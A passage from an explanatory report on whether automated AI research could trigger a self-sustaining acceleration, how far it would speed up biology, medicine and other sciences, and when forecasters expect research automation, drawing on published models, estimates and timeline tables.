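The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate for pre-training only. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole development process. If everything else stayed the same, this would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already meet. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale, would raise it to about 18 per cent. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume,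 which would reduce the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Choosing different published figures is therefore enough to reverse the result. Two of the nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

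### Doublings and papers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found such an acceleration more likely in an earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from AI that can already do all the research and examine what happens next if the hardware stays the same.

Eth and Davidson use a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling needs more papers, because ideas get harder to find. The table shows what happens if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, or only one and a half times as many.

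| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Both cases have diminishing returns, but progress slows down only when the number of papers needed more than doubles each time. Eth and Davidson define the returns to software research as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, returns above 1 are equivalent to an E above 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

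Much of Eth and Davidson's evidence comes from software other than language models. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. They raised their overall estimate to a range of about 1 to 4 because such figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training, each of which they thought might as much as double it. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and AI researchers in this scenario would not. The final range allows for AI research either speeding itself up or failing to, and it depends heavily on adjustments that nobody has measured.

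Full automation would probably speed up research at first even if the returns were below 1. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach millions within a few years. They guess that efficiency might then double every month or two, rather than about every six months as before. If the first doubling took a month and the returns were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months.

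### Many copies of a weaker researcher

In simple models like this, enough weak researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. METR's speedrun test gives this objection some support, because additional spending on agents soon produced little.

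Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and gives two conditions, both necessary, for a self-sustaining acceleration. AI must become able to do more of the tasks quickly enough, or the ones left to people will hold up everything else. It must also get more done per chip on the tasks it can already do, or the company will only spread the same chips over more tasks. In this model, AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

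He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. For the share of tasks, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in its tests. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before, which gives a return of 3.45. He treats a task's length as a complete measure of its difficulty, so he may overestimate progress on short decisions that need good research taste.

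The estimate for efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He compares it with earlier estimates, including two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which warns that the debate relies on less reliable data than most people realise.

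| Kind of software | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess (an earlier study) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

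### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use for trial runs. This could matter more than anything the model includes. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers would have plenty of ideas but might have to wait to test them.

How much this would hold them back depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe two inputs like these with the following formula, in which both have equal weight:

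research effort = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p)

K is experimental compute and L is the labour of people and AI, both measured relative to today. If p is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If K stays at today's level while L grows without limit, Lᵖ shrinks to zero and research effort approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/p) times today's level. The ceiling is 32 when p is −0.2, which would allow an enormous acceleration before progress levelled off, but only 2 when p is −1, which would end the acceleration almost immediately. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also gives a speed-up of about 30 for −0.2.

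Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether computing and staff can replace each other, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when the inputs are good substitutes and 0 when extra labour is useless without extra computing.

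Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which would make a self-sustaining acceleration plausible. But the companies' models had grown, so each experiment near the size of the best model had become more expensive relative to staff. Counting these experiments instead of raw computing power gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which suggests that adding researchers would achieve nothing without also running more large experiments.

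The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption the number of large experiments stays constant, but the second estimate depends on how that number changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent.

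Another dispute is whether better algorithms would let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. Forethought points out that if researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. More efficient algorithms would then increase both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Scaling laws can also reduce the need for large experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

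This helps much less if discoveries require experiments close to the size of the best model. Suppose a company's chips can run ten full-sized experiments a year. Better algorithms make each experiment produce a better model, but they improve the company's best model too, so the chips can still run only ten full-sized experiments a year. If researchers can extrapolate from models a thousandth of the size, they can run 10,000 experiments a year. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, using smaller experiments doesn't change the condition for an explosion unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from them.

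The history of algorithms gives the sceptics some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping once companies stopped adding chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more computing power every year. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could look for algorithms that work well on small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

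### A temporary spurt

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model development than others, which would produce growth spurts. Amdahl's law applies here too. If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, it can never cut the total by more than half. Improvements to that process can keep accelerating while their effect on the total almost disappears.

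Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. There must also be a limit to what any fixed amount of hardware can do, but it could be very far away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after full automation.

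A temporary spurt and the start of a self-sustaining acceleration may look the same at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different model and reaches a similar threshold of 1. The number that has to exceed 1 resembles the reproduction number of a disease, because it compares how strongly one improvement leads to others with how quickly further progress gets harder. A company with enough people and chips can improve its models rapidly while below the threshold, and it can also cross the threshold some time before anyone notices. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled therefore doesn't show whether the company has crossed it.

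Burtsev's model also suggests that the time needed to develop each new AI model limits how fast progress can accelerate. For example, if improvements grow by half in each six-month cycle, they can grow only about 2.3-fold in a year, however many agents a company runs. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle, which Eth and Davidson think it could do by giving up some capability. After a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, it could train its next model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model.

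Several companies might also cross the threshold together even if none of them would alone. If one company's discovery improves another's tools, and the second company's work then helps the first, improvements can multiply across the industry. Measurements at a single company could miss this effect.

All these models hold computing power fixed, but companies with better AI can earn more money and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain an acceleration even when better software alone could not. That acceleration would be slower, because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them. Local opposition can also get projects cancelled, as happened to at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

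## Would automated AI research speed up the other sciences?

Faster AI research produces better models, but a biologist using one still has to grow cells and wait for patients to respond. Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI might therefore do little for medicine or chemistry. The effect depends on how much of the delay in those fields comes from a shortage of good ideas and analysis, which AI could supply, and how much comes from experiments, data, factories and trials.

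### Returns to intelligence

The best-known optimistic answer is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes that "powerful AI" already exists, meaning a model that is more skilled than the most capable people and can work for weeks by itself, order materials and direct experiments. Many copies would run at once, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks what they could do for biology in five to ten years.

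An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take years or decades.
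- **Data.** Amodei used to measure the proteins in biological samples, and his data often didn't show which type of cell a protein came from.
- **Complexity.** The chemical reactions in a body affect each other, so it is hard to change one and predict the result.
- **People.** Clinical trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, for example.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can change these.

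He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, it might work out how to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals.

His timetable starts from an estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Many are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier, since biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Successful projects often had little money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once.

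At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries require earlier ones and scientists have to repeat and adjust experiments a certain number of times.

Amodei admits that the tenfold increase is a guess, and some of his reasons for it are weaker than others. Researchers who make several discoveries may have better equipment and staff as well as more skill. CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, but biologists in the 1990s also had many other leads that would have gone nowhere.

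The calculation also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up as much as major discoveries do. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress and only they become ten times as frequent. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress instead of 100, with 50 from major discoveries and 5 from everything else. Amodei replies that most other progress follows from the major discoveries, but it may follow years later.

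In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says he thinks AI will probably create better AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine, because other limits will increasingly determine how fast science outside AI can go. Several commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed. They thought he was assuming AI only slightly smarter than the best people, and one doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way around the limits he describes. Another suggested that humanlike robots could do experiments at least ten times as fast as human hands. Neither side has much evidence about AI far beyond human ability.

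### A surge that stays in software

Amodei's argument starts from an AI that is already excellent at biology, but automated AI research might not produce such a model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which help with work in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research requires only the narrow capabilities.

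In their model, the pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency still keeps accelerating by itself if the total elasticity E is above 1, but broad capability accelerates only if

E + s > 1

where s is the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If s is zero, both accelerate together. If s is negative, each improvement in algorithms helps less with other work than the last one did.

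The table shows a hypothetical case in which E is 1.2 and s is −0.3, so their sum is only 0.9.

| Doublings of efficiency so far | Growth in efficiency (% a month) | Pass-through | Growth in broad capability (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.41 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

After ten doublings, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability grows only half as fast. An AI company's own research could therefore speed up enormously with hardly any effect on biology.

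Cunningham and colleagues think the pass-through could fall because more computing power may be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while other work lacks the necessary data. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would probably also reach other fields where computers can check the results, such as mathematics and parts of computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

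AI's results so far fit this pattern, since those in mathematics are much more important than those in biology. But biology would lag even if AI were equally good at both, because biological experiments are slow.

Rapid progress that is at first limited to AI research could also speed up other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while working to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after release. Laboratories have little data on many questions, so a model with either ability would be very useful to them.

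It would be hard to tell from current measurements whether a gap is opening. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the effect of efficiency on capability has stayed roughly constant. But they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which could keep rising even if progress slowed on tasks that are harder to check.

### Experiments, data and factories

Robotic laboratories are the most direct way to speed up physical experiments. King traces the self-driving laboratory to the robot Eve, which screened compounds for possible drugs. Robots can work through the night and handle many samples at once, but they can't make a cell divide faster. At Molecule.one, AI planned the first round of reactions in half an hour, but the results took another eight days, so faster planning would barely have shortened the round.

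A better choice of experiments can save much more time. Suppose a biologist has 1,000 equally likely explanations for a disease, and each test takes two weeks and has two possible outcomes. If she tests one explanation at a time, she will need about 500 tests on average, or 19 years. If every test rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and she will finish in 20 weeks. Even a perfect scientist would need ten such tests to be sure of finding the right explanation.

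Real explanations rarely divide so neatly, but the example shows why greater intelligence can help a great deal at first and then stop helping. To make further gains, the biologist would have to run tests in parallel or use a test that reveals more, such as one that measures thousands of genes at once. This supports Amodei's emphasis on measurement tools.

Simulations can replace some experiments. King notes that AI models can already imitate simulations that need a lot of computing power, and that scientists use similar methods in weather forecasting and quantum chemistry. A simulation is less reliable where scientists don't know the rules or simplify them, as in the calculations behind A-Lab's targets.

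Scarce data also limits simulation. AlphaFold can replace many measurements of protein shape because it was trained on the many that biologists had already made. Nobody has a comparable record of how whole cells respond to drugs in every tissue and at every stage of a disease. Robots could help build one, especially if they also recorded failed experiments, but somebody would have to pay for the work and wait for the cells to respond.

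Scientists also need people to manufacture things, such as a compound for one test, a new microscope or a million doses of a drug. AI can help by finding cheaper processes. With the additive TEMPO, for example, a chemist needs on average about a third less starting material to make the same amount of product. To sell the product, a company still has to build or convert a factory and show that each batch is pure.

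### Clinical trials

The US Food and Drug Administration gives these rough figures for each phase of a drug's trials.

| | Participants | Length | Drugs that go on to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Clinical trials alone can take more than six years, not counting the time between them. A drug that AI discovers in the fifth year of Amodei's compressed century might not reach patients until after the decade is over.

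Amodei's answer is that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb for comparing a drug with a placebo shows why this matters:

patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ. A trial of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, or 800 in total, while a trial of a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25 per group. If hospitals can recruit 40 patients a month and doctors follow each patient for a year, the weak drug's trial takes 32 months and the strong drug's takes just over 13. The strong drug's trial needs a sixteenth of the patients but takes about 40 per cent as long, because the year of follow-up stays the same.

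Safety also sets a minimum number of people who must be tested. If 25 people take a drug and none has a particular serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, doctors need about 3,000 people to take the drug without having the side effect. A regulator might accept more uncertainty for a drug that cures a fatal cancer, but probably not for one that healthy people take to slow ageing.

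Amodei argues that trials can go faster, citing the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough, and he expects the whole process to take about a year for drugs that work very well. But the vaccines had unusual advantages. Infections were so common that large trials could produce results within months, whereas researchers testing an Alzheimer's drug have to wait for the disease to progress. Governments also paid for production of the vaccines before the results were in.

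AI could also help by picking better drugs to test. Based on the figures in the table, about 60 of every 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2 and nothing else changed, about 120 would. Patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of phase 1 trials, though each drug would take just as long to arrive. It is too early to know whether AI can do this, because few drugs it helped design have reached late trials.

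Researchers could also replace a slow measurement with a faster one. If a blood test reliably predicted whether a drug would delay dementia, a trial might take months instead of years. But researchers need at least one long study to show that the test predicts dementia. Amodei thinks faster ways to test drugs will be especially important for ageing, which takes decades.

### Archives and instruments

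Some sciences have more data than people can analyse. King mentions astronomical observatories and genome sequencing among the sources of this data. Better AI could speed up these fields almost as soon as it becomes available. Anthropic's agents, for example, finished their search for new enzymes in less than a day.

Such a speed-up may not last. An observatory might have 1,000 unexamined sets of observations, a telescope that adds 100 a year, and astronomers who can study 50 a year. An AI system that can study 1,000 a year would start off 20 times as fast as the astronomers, but it would clear the backlog in a little over 13 months. After that, it could study only the 100 new sets that arrive each year, twice the astronomers' old rate, unless the observatory added another telescope.

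The example is too pessimistic in one respect. Scientists can use old data to investigate new questions, as Anthropic's agents did with other researchers' 2022 experiment. But analysis alone can't always settle a question. Biologists still need experiments to learn what those enzymes do, and Kosmos was much less reliable at interpreting data than at analysing it.

Other questions depend on measurements that nobody has made. A particle physicist who wants to know what happens at higher energies may need a bigger accelerator, which Amodei gives as an example of a tool AI could help build. AI might improve the design or reduce the cost, but construction would still take years. Many fields contain both kinds of question. A geneticist can spend a week searching existing genomes for a gene linked to a disease, then years finding out whether a drug that blocks it is safe.

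### Research or ordinary work?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that companies would earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research. The argument rests on an estimate that private and public research combined produced only about a fifth of the growth in American output per worker since 1988. By the same estimate, about half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

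Adding labour of all kinds also raises output more than adding research does. Epoch AI estimates that 10 per cent more labour would raise American output by about 6 per cent, while 10 per cent more research would raise it by a little over 1 per cent. The research figure would be only about 3 per cent even if research were responsible for all the growth that more workers and equipment can't explain.

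These numbers support Epoch AI's claim about total value, but they are weaker evidence that research should be a low priority. Research is a small part of all labour, so adding 10 per cent to it is much cheaper than adding 10 per cent to all labour, and each extra dollar may achieve more there. Output is also a poor measure of what Amodei cares about. AI could transform biology even if it earned most of its money from office work, since a cheap cure for a common disease could save millions of lives while adding little to economic statistics.

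Epoch AI expects that even after AI can do all research, it will speed up medicine and technology mainly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. It points out that computers and laboratory machines have already automated large parts of research without a dramatic acceleration in progress, which suggests that the remaining parts were the bottleneck. If the main delays are in building laboratories, running trials and manufacturing drugs, robots that can do ordinary physical work may help biology more than many more AI theorists would.

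Broad automation could take a long time to remove the physical limits on science. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares AI leaders' predictions about science with the productivity paradox, the observation that computers spread widely for years before economists could see much benefit in the statistics. The executives' forecasts may turn out to be too low, as many forecasts about AI have, but nothing in them suggests that broad automation is about to remove those limits.

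### More papers, less understanding

AI might even slow science down. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), start from the fact that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the older ones about as important as the newer ones. In 1970, about 90 per cent of the discoveries that won a Nobel prize were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were.

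Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growing number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many, so when more appear, they rely on already famous ones and overlook unusual ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which discourages risky projects that might produce one paper in five years. AI makes papers easier to write but doesn't change these incentives.

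AI can also spread mistakes, because using an AI tool takes less skill than noticing its errors. Narayanan and Kapoor report that misuse of machine learning, most of it before chatbots, had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another team reviewed over 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19 and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

Accurate predictions could also do harm if they lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who thought the planets went around the Earth added small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits whenever their predictions were wrong. The predictions became very good, so accuracy gave astronomers no reason to change the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI could help bad theories survive in the same way in many fields at once.

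Their last concern is that AI will solve problems without helping people to understand them. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many important results about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He thought there was still plenty to discover, but his proofs were hard to follow and he had already solved the most prestigious problems. Tao has warned of a similar risk, on a much larger scale, from AI efforts to finish other people's problems.

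The evidence for a slowdown is strongest for progress relative to the money and people involved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is less clear whether total progress has slowed. Some of the measures are also doubtful. The Nobel committees may simply take longer to recognise good work, and one widely used measure of disruptive research doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive.

The argument about attention applies less to AI systems that can read everything. An agent could search for good ideas that nobody has cited. But if models are biased towards what scientists already believe, as Bisht and colleagues argue, the models may miss the same papers that people do.

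A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum fairly objected that the essay describes the language models of 2025, while people like Amodei are predicting what far more capable systems will do. Amodei's virtual biologist would run experiments and invent new methods, and if it found a drug that cured a disease, patients would benefit even if other people published many bad papers. The essay is more convincing about the next few years, when people will still have to decide which of AI's results to trust.

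The loss of understanding also matters more in some fields than in others. Pure mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, whereas a weather forecaster can use a good prediction without knowing how the model produced it. Narayanan and Kapoor place most sciences between the two. They advise developers to build tools that find errors in scientific code or help people understand results, rather than more tools for reviewing the literature.

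## When do forecasters expect research to be automated?

Published forecasts of when research will be automated range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they are also predicting different events. One is an AI system doing a skilled AI researcher's work while people still decide what it works on. Another, which might come later, is AI companies developing new models with no people involved. A third is frequent major discoveries in other sciences, which the need for physical experiments could delay until long after the other two.

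### What each forecast is about

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "legitimate AI researcher" in October 2025. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) takes this to mean a system that can handle entire research projects by itself. In September 2026 OpenAI described a system that works under human supervision. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) expects this system to set its own research questions and to need less human input than today's agents, though OpenAI has not said how much less.

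The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by whether an AI company would choose AI alone over people alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI that the company would keep using for software engineering even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI that the company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without any AI. A company could therefore reach either milestone and still get its best results from people and AI together.

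In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months.

Jack Clark's forecast is about an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without people. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher in pre-training said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

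Other forecasts concern AI's general ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two questions with very different definitions, neither of which requires the AI to do research. Its "weakly general" system has to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Its "first general AI system" also has to assemble a model car from instructions.

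The best-known date for the other sciences is 2050, the Nobel Turing Challenge's goal for AI to make a Nobel-worthy discovery. Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, told Scientific American that this could happen much sooner.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Made in | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Company target |
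| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) | April 2026 | Model based on time horizons |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | September 2026 | Tentative extrapolations |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Model and METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| Clark | AI that can build its successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | Judgement based on benchmark trends |
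| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 (median, if it arrives before 2100) | April–May 2026 | Survey |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Nobel Turing Challenge | Nobel-worthy discovery by an autonomous AI | 2050 | 2016 | Goal |
| Rodriques | Nobel-worthy discovery by AI | "By 2030 at the latest" | October 2025 | Judgement |

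Chan and colleagues' date deserves some weight because the group includes Hinton, Bengio, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. But they present it as the result of some tentative extrapolations, not as a prediction they all share.

Different definitions probably don't fully explain the gap of more than 20 years between these forecasts. AI might get very good at AI research before it can do every other office job, so a forecaster could consistently expect an automated AI researcher in 2028 and the institute's AGI much later. But most people who expect AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 would also expect it to master law and accounting well before 2050, so the median expert must doubt the early dates. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

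None of these forecasts gives a date for frequent discoveries in other sciences. King, an organiser of the Nobel Turing Challenge, wrote in August 2026 that progress towards its goal was ahead of schedule. Ten months earlier he had said that winning Nobel prizes might take AI 10 years or 50. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Scientific American that AI can accelerate science, but he dismissed as hype the idea that a machine could make such discoveries without human scientists.

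### From task length to a date

Many of the forecasts for AI research rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can choose a starting point, a doubling time and a target, and calculate a date:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / start)

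Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. Suppose AI could replace a researcher once its horizon reached 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work. That is seven doublings from 16 hours. The horizon would reach that length in August 2028 if it doubled every four months, or in May 2030 if it doubled every seven.

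METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that recent models' horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months, which means roughly a tenfold increase each year instead of a 3.3-fold one. It also considers a return to the slower rate by the end of 2026. If the doubling time went from four months to seven in December 2026, the example would give a date of November 2029.

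The time horizon an automated coder would need is even less certain than the rate at which horizons are growing. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires from three years to one, at an 80 per cent success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut brings the forecast date forward by about 6 months at the faster growth rate and 11 months at the slower one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

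An AI researcher that fails half the time would also need a lot of checking. At 80 per cent success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about four hours, so it needs two more doublings, which adds 8 or 14 months. Failures matter especially in long projects. A 2025 study reported by Scientific American found that 57 AI agents could complete specific research tasks about 70 per cent of the time but whole projects only 1 per cent of the time. An agent with an independent 70 per cent chance of completing each step would finish about 1 per cent of 13-step projects. This calculation ignores agents' ability to sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, and agents have improved since the study.

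The starting point is also uncertain. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that most of the tasks originally used to measure its horizons took people eight hours or less. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to get around this by converting the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a horizon of 87 hours. The conversion assumes that the relationship between scores and horizons stays the same well beyond the tasks METR has tested.

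The table shows how the dates change with the starting point. The last row uses real work at OpenAI instead of a benchmark.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,048 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 7 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| 4 hours at 80% success (same model) | 9 | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| 87 hours at 50% success (same model, estimated from the index) | 4.6 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
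| 16 minutes at 80% success (OpenAI's agents, October 2026) | 12.9 | February 2031 | April 2034 |

### Untidy tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of agents. He found that agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons estimated from index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

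Researchers' requests are often vaguer than benchmark tasks, which explains part of the gap. METR also expected some difference because it times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast.

Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can safely give an agent. They are less useful for calculating a date, because the target should be shorter when the horizon is measured on real tasks. Forecasters who require a year on benchmark tasks do so partly because real work is harder, so a month of real work might be enough. Starting from 16 minutes, AI would reach a month in November 2029 at the faster rate or March 2032 at the slower one.

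Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's November report looks more favourable at lower success rates:

| Time a person would need | Agents' success without help, March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23 | 46 |
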